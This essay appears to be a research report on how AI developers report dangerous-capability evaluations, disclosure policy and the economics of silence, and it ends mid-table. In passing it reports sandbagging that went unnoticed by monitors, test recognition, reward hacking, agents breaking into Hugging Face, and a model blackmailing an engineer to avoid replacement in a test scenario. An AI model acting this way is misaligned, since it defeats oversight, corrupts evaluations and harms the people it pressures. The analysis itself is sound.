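noze also points out that OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without the safeguards it uses in production. Ordinary customers get a version that blocks exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

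noze's table compares Astra only with other models. On ExploitGym, another test of attacking software, Astra scored 42.4%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 30.3%. These figures show that Astra leads, but they don't tell a reader how it would do against a professional hacker given the same tasks.

### Strong scores offered as evidence of safety

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He concluded that the results mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models lacked dangerous abilities.

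OpenAI reported four biological tests of o3. It described one as close to saturation, meaning that the model had little room left to improve on it. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still placed o3 below its High threshold, without explaining why these results were compatible with that decision or what results would have changed it.

Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave no human scores. It concluded that the model did not consistently help with the hardest stages of making a weapon. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert, or safe even if it was stronger.

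Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests mattered for its conclusions. Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds absurd. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had said that a set of biology questions had become too easy to rule anything out. It did not repeat that warning for Claude 4 and reported only that its models were below the threshold.

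The cyber results had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges, yet its deep research tool solved 70% of them. OpenAI did not say what percentage would be enough. Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three simulated networks, two of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed.

A company could reasonably set its threshold for concern well above the average human score, because these tests are short and tidy, while making a weapon takes months of work in which small mistakes accumulate. A model might beat experts on multiple-choice questions and still give poor guidance in a laboratory. But the company would have to make that argument in its report, and a test that is too easy to show that a model is dangerous is also a poor basis for claiming that it is safe.

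### How several attempts change a score

Stein-Perlman also thought the companies' tests brought out too little of their models' capabilities. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and it scored 0.24. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. The difference between those two scores is ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests, though Anthropic warned that the scores weren't directly comparable.

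The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on one attempt per task. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

For example, suppose a model has a 15% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of failing all eight of eight attempts is 0.85^8, or about 27%, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 73%. These numbers are illustrative, and Google DeepMind may have used a different number of attempts or a score that was not a success rate.

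Real attempts are rarely as independent as the formula assumes. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, noze reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had a 55.9% chance of success, the second figure would be about 96%. Sol probably solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so extra attempts helped less than the formula predicts. Astra scored 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

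The score over several attempts is more relevant when an attacker can tell whether an attempt succeeded. A hacker finds out quickly whether an attack worked and can run the model again, but someone with eight different laboratory protocols may have no easy way of knowing which one is right.

The choice of what to count has a similar effect. Quartz (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 found software flaws in 79.4% of Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz tests, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. When the models had to turn the flaws into working attacks, Opus 5 succeeded 4 times and Mythos 5 13 times. A report with only the first pair of figures would have made the two models look about equally dangerous.

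### Results with and without safeguards

Refusals also make scores harder to interpret. SecureBio, a research organisation that writes biological tests for AI models, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its sets. A model that refuses 50 of 100 questions and answers 40 of the other 50 correctly scores 40% if refusals count as wrong answers and 80% if the tester leaves them out. The higher score is a better measure of the model's knowledge, because the lower one also depends on its safeguards.

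Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had disclosed about models from 2024. They found that the companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards, had no common methods, and often described results too vaguely to be useful to policymakers.

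OpenAI did best, with detailed comparisons of the two versions of o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how often it refused, and did not report how the model behaved with its safeguards on. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. It also let customers train some versions further on data of their choice, which is an easy way to remove those safeguards.

To show why both results matter, Bowen and colleagues tested four models on chemistry. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a public test that models almost never refuse to answer. They treated the scores as a rough minimum for each model's underlying ability. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

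| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Comparing the models' risks requires both accuracy and compliance figures. GPT-4o and o1 had similar accuracy, but GPT-4o complied several times as often. o1's compliance was close to that of Claude and Gemini, but it was more capable at chemistry, so the theft of its weights would be more dangerous. GPT-4o therefore needs better refusals, while o1 needs better security.

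The percentages are rough because there were only 39 requests, so 10–15% means four to six answers. Bowen and colleagues drew their conclusions for two possible danger thresholds, 60% and 80% accuracy, and neither is an established measure of whether a model can help make a weapon. They present the exercise as a demonstration, not a safety assessment of the four models.

Bowen and colleagues also defend testing a model's refusals after a developer has shown that the model can't help with a weapon. The next model may be more capable, and the developer will want to know by then whether its refusals work, even though the tests look redundant when one good reason to believe the current model is safe is enough. Bowen and colleagues accept the more practical objection that building a version without safeguards creates something worth stealing, and they recommend strict limits on access.

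Since then, labeling a test "with" or "without" safeguards has become too crude, because a developer can train a model to refuse and also add separate programs that block dangerous answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of attempts to trick the model while those added protections were switched off. Anthropic likewise tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its extra production safeguards, and Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Both results describe models that had safety training but lacked the added protections in the product customers use.

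### STREAM, a standard for reporting

With so many choices affecting a score, one remedy is a checklist of what to disclose. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed one for question sets and similar tests on chemistry and biology, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- how the test relates to a threat, including a sample question and the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out
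- how the developer built and graded the test
- which version of the model it tested and how it elicited the model's ability
- the scores, with a measure of uncertainty
- how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison would not make sense
- how the developer interpreted the results, how long it had to do so before release, and whether anyone disagreed

STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could meet every criterion with a test that was far too easy, but readers would be able to see that. McCaslin and colleagues compare STREAM to the reporting rules for clinical trials. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

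*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. The reports met fewer criteria for any single test. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest counts for a single test were 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

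None of the three reports included a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated what results would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported on 33 private questions about bioweapons without showing any of them. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required facts that anyone could look up or detailed planning.

Google DeepMind gave no human scores to compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so Reed and colleagues added them from other publications. The model beat human experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests, which makes the model look better than it should.

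Their clearest example concerns the VCT, the virology test that Anthropic later used on Mythos 5.1. OpenAI asked o3 to pick a single correct answer to each question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. When SecureBio required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format did not show. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

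Reed and colleagues had also helped write STREAM, so they were unlikely to question its criteria. But two of them scored most tests separately before the group settled disagreements, and the group asked the companies' safety teams to comment. All three reports predate STREAM, so the study records what companies did before they had a checklist.

### What the 2026 reports repair

The largest improvement since Stein-Perlman's review is that Anthropic and OpenAI no longer present strong biology scores as evidence that their leading models are safe. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as having crossed CB-1. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for both biology and AI self-improvement, and it is the first model rated High for self-improvement that OpenAI has released to outsiders. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI for admitting this.

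OpenAI has also changed its virology test. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) lists a "multi-select" version, which should avoid the problem that hid o3's improvement.

Descriptions of individual tests can now be quite specific. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers during training. The sample is small, but OpenAI reported its size, so readers can take it into account.

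OpenAI also keeps a dated list of changes to its Astra card. On 9 September it added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not prove the model is reliable. On 22 September it corrected scores on a medical test that it had set up wrongly.

The problem of unexplained marks is only partly fixed. Anthropic publishes the 0.80 mark for its long virology tasks but gives no reason there for choosing it, and Mowshowitz's question about CB-2 remains open. The marks matter more for CB-2, where Anthropic relies on its judgment that a model falls short, than for CB-1, which Anthropic already assumes its models have crossed.

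Better reporting does less to solve sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, because a developer can disclose its prompts, tools and number of attempts and still be unable to rule it out. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to sandbag, could do so without its monitors noticing. This does not show that Astra sandbags without being told to. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and its scores on some biological tests fell slightly. He worried that it might be holding back.

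### Thin and missing reports

Two companies have published detailed model cards, but reports for several well-known models from other companies included few or no results on dangerous capabilities. xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 without a model card.

| Model | What the developer published | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) | On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, one sentence saying that it had found no meaningful uplift | Bowen and colleagues |
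| Alibaba's Qwen-2 (2024) | A brief test of refusals on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy | Bowen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | No safety evaluation | Bowen and colleagues |
| Meta's Llama 4 (2025) | A statement that it had tested biological and cyber abilities, without results | Stein-Perlman |
| Amazon's Nova models | A mention of some red-teaming, without results | Stein-Perlman |

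Meta's sentence about Llama 3.1 states a conclusion without giving a score or a method. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether it referred to the model with or without safeguards. The difference matters especially for Llama because Meta lets anyone download the weights, and users can then train the model not to refuse.

Google's reporting on Gemini 3 Pro, one of its leading models, was also thin. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz compared Google's short overview with Anthropic's 150-page card for Claude Opus 4.5. Google described many tests without sharing their results. Mowshowitz found several such cases in Anthropic's card too, and said he understood the reasons but still disliked the practice. In *GPT 5.5* (2026), he called OpenAI's card for GPT 5.5 "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones.

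Length is a poor measure of openness, since a short report with a clear mark, a human score and a sample question can be more useful than 150 pages without them. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out sample questions or elicitation methods because these could help attackers, reveal something commercially valuable or end up in the training data of later models. These reasons don't explain leaving out the number of questions in a published test, or human expert scores that anyone can look up. McCaslin and colleagues point to intense time pressure as another cause, since several teams often have to finish the tests and the report before a commercial launch.

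## Three positions on publishing evaluation results

A developer that leaves sample questions or elicitation methods out of a report may be keeping dangerous information from attackers or covering up a weak test, and readers usually can't tell which. There are roughly three positions on how much developers should disclose: publish by default, withhold most detail, or share different amounts with different audiences.

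The table compares the three positions across the six levels of detail. It simplifies them, and most of the people named below would change a cell or two.

| Level of detail | Publish by default | Withhold most detail | Disclose by audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the developer ran the test | Public | Public | Public |
| The verdict | Public, soon after the finding | Public for high thresholds, with more at release | Public |
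| The scores | Public | Private if they reveal a new kind of attack or a lead over rivals | Public summary; full scores for authorities |
| The method | Public, apart from hazardous details | A general description | General description for the public; details for vetted reviewers |
| The reasoning from scores to verdict | Public, with limited redactions | Mostly private | Public summary; full argument for authorities and vetted reviewers |
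| The test items and transcripts | A sample, where that is safe | Private | Vetted reviewers, and sometimes nobody outside the company |

All three positions normally make the verdict public, so the argument is mostly about the lower four rows and about timing.

### Publish by default

Outsiders who don't know a test result can't tell whether it triggers the promises in the developer's safety framework. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

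Publishing a verdict doesn't solve this problem, because the company reaches that verdict itself. Publishing scores may not solve it either. Transformer cites an analyst who had read OpenAI's biological results for o1-preview, an earlier model, and still couldn't tell whether the model met the company's definition of high risk. The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell. So the argument about promises supports publishing the reasoning as well as the scores.

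**Early warning.** Wildeford also wants companies to disclose dangerous abilities closer to the time they notice them, so that others can prepare. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had already worked out a way to do this in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), an article for TIME. They had disagreed about the stronger California bill that Newsom vetoed, but they agreed on four measures:

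- When a company first observes a major new capability, as defined by its own safety plan, it should tell the public that the model has the capability but not how the company achieved it.
- Companies should publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- They should publish their safety cases, with redactions, including those for models they use only internally. Outsiders could criticise these arguments, but no regulator would have to approve them.
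- The law should protect employees who report violations or extreme risks.

Kokotajlo and Ball pointed out that the leading companies say they want democratic deliberation about AI, which "is simply impossible" if the public and even many experts have no idea what the companies are building. An uninformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. They also worried that only the companies and a few senior officials would know about extremely capable systems, and they considered such secrecy incompatible with republican government.

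OpenAI did something close to their first measure in August 2026 with its early warning about Astra, which SB 53 did not require.

Kokotajlo and Ball suggested that the government's AI Safety Institute could make such announcements without naming the company. Keeping the company anonymous would be difficult now because so few companies build the most capable models that rivals could often guess which one it was. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also become a less reliable channel. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story in which unnamed sources said the Trump administration had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews.

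METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes a similar case for models that nobody outside the company can use. Someone could steal such a model, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue aims of its own. METR argues that if a company imposes these risks on the public, the public deserves to know what the company is doing about them. Knowledge can also protect people directly. For example, people who know that a model can produce extremely realistic images can be more suspicious of the images they see.

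METR does not want companies to share everything. It concedes that transparency "does sometimes trade off against security" and compares dangerous capabilities to software flaws, which researchers don't always announce immediately.

Published results and test details can help outside researchers correct bad tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* uses published scores, including some from Anthropic's system cards, to show that most public multiple-choice biology tests have become too easy. Models mostly scored below human experts on these tests in early 2023 but later clearly surpassed the experts. Outsiders could not have shown this from the companies' verdicts alone. Reed and colleagues likewise needed OpenAI's published score and question format to show that an easier version of the virology test had hidden o3's improvement.

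### Christiano's argument about surprise

Paul Christiano, who then ran the research centre that housed ARC Evals, METR's predecessor, made a broader case for openness in 2023. He argued that sharing information about what language models can and cannot do makes powerful AI considerably less dangerous, even if it also attracts investment and speeds up progress. This information included test tasks, results, descriptions of strengths and weaknesses, and even small improvements to AI agents' design where these are hard to separate from the results. ARC Evals had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without publishing transcripts, and he thought it should eventually share much more.

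Much of Christiano's argument is about being surprised by what a model can do. A company that underestimates its model will probably spend too little on security, or may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond to dangerous abilities they know about. People who work with models every day already know roughly what the models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

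Christiano then compared this benefit with the harm from faster progress. Suppose that publishing something about AI agents brings progress forward by one day. He guessed that this would slow later progress by about half a day, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements. He also thought a day of preparation was worth about twice as much once AI systems were powerful, because researchers could then study the real dangers. By these estimates, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now.

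That result depends heavily on the half-day estimate, for which Christiano was sympathetic to any value from 0 to 0.9. At 0, the world loses a day and gains nothing, while at 0.9 it gains the equivalent of 1.8 days for the day it loses. Across all kinds of information about capabilities, he guessed that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

Christiano called that ratio a wild guess, and nobody has measured any of its components. He also thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI because they worked through steps that people could read and judge. That view is harder to defend now that companies train agents heavily through reinforcement learning, and agents trained this way have broken into Hugging Face. But a reader can reject his optimism about agents and still support publication on the grounds that it is dangerous for governments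 and companies to underestimate AI, as long as publication doesn't speed up progress too much.

### Complete openness

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, goes much further. Its *AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes "total research transparency" as part of a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Companies would make nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments public, while keeping model weights and some training data secret. The group very roughly estimates that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects, compared with 47% if auditors released only redacted reports. It accepts the extra leakage because it considers poor regulation a bigger danger than secret projects.

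In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee who worked on its Frontier Risk Report supports total transparency. METR had to tie every question it asked the companies to the risk of misaligned AI, which left little room to discover problems it hadn't thought of. Because the companies could redact what they shared, for several months only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. When more people saw it, they raised many new considerations. But the writer calls total transparency "a very tall order" because it would wipe out companies' extremely valuable intellectual property. The writer expects the world will have to make do with outside audits.

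### Withhold most detail

Hardly anyone argues that companies should keep evaluation results secret in general, but it is much more common for companies to do so. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. The firm found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

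The US government also withholds a great deal. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose which companies took part.

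In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a columnist partly defends secrecy, arguing that early knowledge of what a model can do in cyberattacks could be strategically valuable and that a government would want to keep it private anyway. The columnist concedes that secret tests don't inspire confidence. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts secrecy for details that could help someone carry out an attack, but the longer version of the analysis argues that there is no justification for hiding the criteria or the definition of a covered model.

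Results can also stay secret for political convenience, though nobody offers this as a justification. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a US government exercise in which participants found 139 new ways around AI systems' safeguards. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the finished report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

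The serious arguments for withholding results are narrower, and many come from people who also favour openness. The fullest list is in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, with Kokotajlo, Christiano and Yoshua Bengio among the co-authors. The paper recommends reporting results to outsiders and then explains how this could go wrong.

A result might show that a new kind of attack is possible, which could encourage governments to invest in it. Shevlane and colleagues cite the saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it could be built. This is the one argument in the paper that could justify withholding a verdict. It applies best to abilities that nobody expects, and is weaker for abilities like finding software flaws, which many companies already advertise.

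Publishing test questions and elicitation methods carries a different danger, because an attacker could train a model on the questions or use the methods to get dangerous help from a similar model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities as potentially sensitive. Published questions can also stop working as tests if they end up in a model's training data. Shevlane and colleagues compare deliberate training on a safety test to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggest keeping some tests private.

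Rivals also read the results, and a company that learns it is behind might rush its next model and spend less time on safety. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest that developers promptly tell each other about alignment problems but disclose dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold. Further detail could wait until release.

*Consider keeping your threat models private* raises the possibility that descriptions of dangerous behaviour could teach future models to behave that way. Anthropic researchers trained models on documents claiming that Claude often "reward hacks", or cheats to score well on a task. In the largest model they tested, this roughly doubled the rate of cheating. The post still favours public discussion of most threats, because the researchers used as many as 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) and Anthropic's usual later training removed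 the effect. Its author would keep a threat private only if it were new, hard to think of or especially horrific.

**Trade secrets and lawsuits.** Companies have their own reasons to withhold information. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* then reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

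Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said its previous evaluators decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text. Neither company defended secrecy as a general principle, though a right to approve reports could have much the same effect.

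Companies may also fear that outsiders will find misconduct that damages their reputation or exposes them to lawsuits, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. California's suit against OpenAI makes this fear more concrete because it relies partly on the company's public assurances about safety. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to publish less. A company that had to publish everything it found might also test less thoroughly.

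Together, these arguments make a good case for withholding some test items, some elicitation methods and an occasional surprising result, but a much weaker one for withholding the explanation for a verdict.

### Disclose by audience

A detail that would help an attacker may also be what a regulator needs, so many people want to give regulators more detail than the public. Bowen and colleagues recommend requiring companies to give approved government bodies results for their models both with and without safeguards, and setting a lower minimum for public reports. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a companion post from their organisation, FAR.AI, says companies should at least tell the public whether a model exceeds a danger threshold fixed in advance. It also asks companies to consider publishing raw scores, and says government institutes should be able to test the model without its safeguards.

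The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar scheme. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information into what should be made public, what should be shared within trusted networks and what should be disclosed privately.

Researchers were already limiting access to detailed results informally in 2023. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023) includes selected responses from a model but omits the detailed chat logs. Readers with a legitimate interest could ask for more logs, and the researchers would consider each request individually.

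The laws in California and Europe follow the same pattern, with summaries for the public and more information for officials. Google DeepMind promises less to both in its framework. According to the text that Stelling and colleagues quote, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This information "may" include evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to publish evaluation reports when the company releases a model.

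Even if results are shared only among specialists, someone has to decide which specialists receive which results. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers how much the British and American safety institutes should share with other governments' institutes. Sharing detailed results would increase trust between the institutes, but sharing some of them unilaterally could damage relations with the developers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure to outside evaluators. More information about a company's own tests helps evaluators check its safety claims, but increases security risks and the company's workload.

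In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider item by item what developers should disclose about a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They weigh the benefits and risks of each disclosure and suggest ways to reduce the risks. Companies could use this analysis for both public system cards and private reports to regulators.

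Disclosure by audience can still give the public a detailed account. Charnock, Williams and colleagues discuss embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work within a company and have access similar to its employees'. Their paper lists four options for what to give the public: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They recommend a detailed report at least every three months, covering the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company hasn't yet addressed. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

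A company that followed this advice would publish more than most do today. Anthropic's 2026 proposal sets a similarly high standard for public risk reports. In practice, such a rule would differ from publishing by default mainly in who decides the exceptions.

At the other extreme, the public sees only a verdict and has to trust whoever saw the rest of the results. That trust is hard to justify if the public doesn't know who the reviewers were or what standard they applied. The Cato Institute makes this criticism of the White House framework.

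### Would the public misread the results?

Some people worry that ordinary readers will misunderstand what companies publish. In May 2025, Anthropic released a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. It described a fictional scenario in which the model learned that a company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model frequently threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to force a choice between blackmail and accepting shutdown, but news outlets ran headlines saying that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail".

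Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, worried that the backlash to Claude's card would lead other companies to disclose less. She noted that Google had published its Gemini 2.5 Pro card weeks late and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one. But those cases date from March and April, too early for the backlash to have caused them.

Shevlane and colleagues warn that people may trust reassuring results too much and release a risky model as a consequence. Some readers dismiss alarming results as marketing. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won’t Be Released* recalls that a Gizmodo writer saw the 2026 leaks that revealed Anthropic's Mythos model as fitting the industry's habit of talking up a model's dangers to show how powerful it is.

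Withholding detail would make most of these misreadings worse. The blackmail headlines misled readers by leaving out the artificial setup, but anyone could correct them by reading the system card. If Anthropic had published only a verdict such as "the model sometimes resorts to blackmail", nobody outside the company could have corrected that impression. Publishing nothing doesn't prevent alarm either, since the first news of Mythos came from leaks.

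Most people will never read a system card, but they don't need to if specialists do it for them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares seven companies' published tests in a table. For Claude Opus 4, it lists more than ten biological and chemical evaluations, notes that the results include human comparisons, and gives the page numbers. The entry for DeepSeek R1 is "None". A reader with no training in biology can understand that difference.

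Specialists can also notice things a company would prefer them to miss. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a 319-page system card, researchers and developers objected within hours to one paragraph about limits on the model, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had initially decided to obscure when it was applying certain safeguards. Fortune reported the next day that the company had apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

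This works less well for companies that attract less attention, because a misleading paragraph in an obscure model's card may go unnoticed. Developers can help by explaining results in plain language beside the technical detail. Shevlane and colleagues suggest videos or interactive demonstrations for policymakers and the public, with the evaluation results attached as evidence. Because better reports can reduce the risk of misreading, that risk is a poor reason to publish less.

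### The facts that divide them

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on three questions of fact. One is whether publication makes developers behave better. If companies test more carefully and keep more of their promises when outsiders can read the results, withholding them has a serious downside. But the case for publishing by default is much weaker if companies respond to publication by running fewer tests or making vaguer promises.

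Another question is how much harm publication does. Christiano could accept some acceleration because he thought the benefits were several times larger. Someone who expects published methods to help attackers substantially, or published scores to make rivals cut corners, will put the ratio of benefit to harm much lower.

Limited disclosure may be able to replace publication if regulators and vetted reviewers can understand the evidence, criticise it freely and make a company act on it. A good summary may then be enough for the public. But if companies choose their reviewers and edit the findings, or governments keep quiet for political reasons, the public may need to see much more of the evidence.

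## Whether publication improves what developers do

In the early 1980s, economists began asking when a company will reveal bad news about its own products. They first predicted that most companies would do so without any law, because customers will assume the worst about a company that stays silent. AI developers often stay silent anyway, and the reasons silence does them little harm suggest which disclosure rules would change their behaviour.

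### Why silence should look like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may withhold the count but may not lie about it.

A seller with 100 apples in a box will say so, because that gets the best price. Buyers then know that a seller who says nothing has at most 99, so a seller with 99 also does better by saying so, and the same reasoning applies to each smaller number. Buyers end up taking "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, and silence to mean an empty box. Economists call this process unravelling.

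Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman facing a customer, and also applied the model to a regulated firm facing its regulator. If the customer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the customer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

Several of this theory's assumptions don't hold for AI. Under the theory, any developer with a reassuring test result would publish it, so readers could treat every missing report as a sign of an alarming result. But SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese models, and it would be unreasonable to conclude that the other 826 are all dangerous.

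Buyers must be able to check what the seller tells them. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A developer's statement that its model gives "no meaningful uplift" is closer to the doctor's claim.

Readers can interpret a seller's silence only if sellers also agree on what counts as good news. Restaurants don't advertise dirty kitchens, but OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on a hacking test among the model's achievements. A high score may worry a regulator and please an investor, so readers can't be sure whether a developer that publishes nothing is hiding a high score or a low one.

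Finally, buyers have to be suspicious enough of silence. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a laboratory game in which one player knew a product's quality and could reveal it to another. According to Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*, the informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and the others overestimated quality when it wasn't disclosed. In the model in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, a small fraction of customers who always assume a product is safe is enough to make companies less inclined to disclose, and it raises profits for safer and less safe products alike.

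### When nobody knows whether a developer has tested

In Grossman's example, the seller always knows how many apples there are. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the company's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes it, a manager may have no information and can't prove that he has none. A manager with bad news can therefore pretend to have no news, so unravelling stops partway.

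A simple example shows how much a developer can hide this way. Suppose every model has a safety level that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe). Each developer has probability p of having tested its model, regardless of how safe the model is. A developer that has tested knows the safety level and can prove it, while one that hasn't has nothing to publish. Outsiders can't tell the silent developers apart, so they judge each one's model by the average safety level of the group.

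A developer that has tested will publish a result above that average and withhold a result below it. Call the cutoff t. The silent group then consists of two kinds of developer:

- Those that haven't tested make up 1 − p of all developers, and their average safety is 1/2.
- Those that tested and found a level below t make up pt of all developers, and their average safety is t/2.

The average safety of the silent group is therefore:

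[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well by publishing, in which case outsiders believe t, or by staying silent, in which case they believe the average. So the average must equal t. Multiplying out gives:

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

The positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Probability of having tested (p) | Cutoff (t) | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
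|---|---|---|---|
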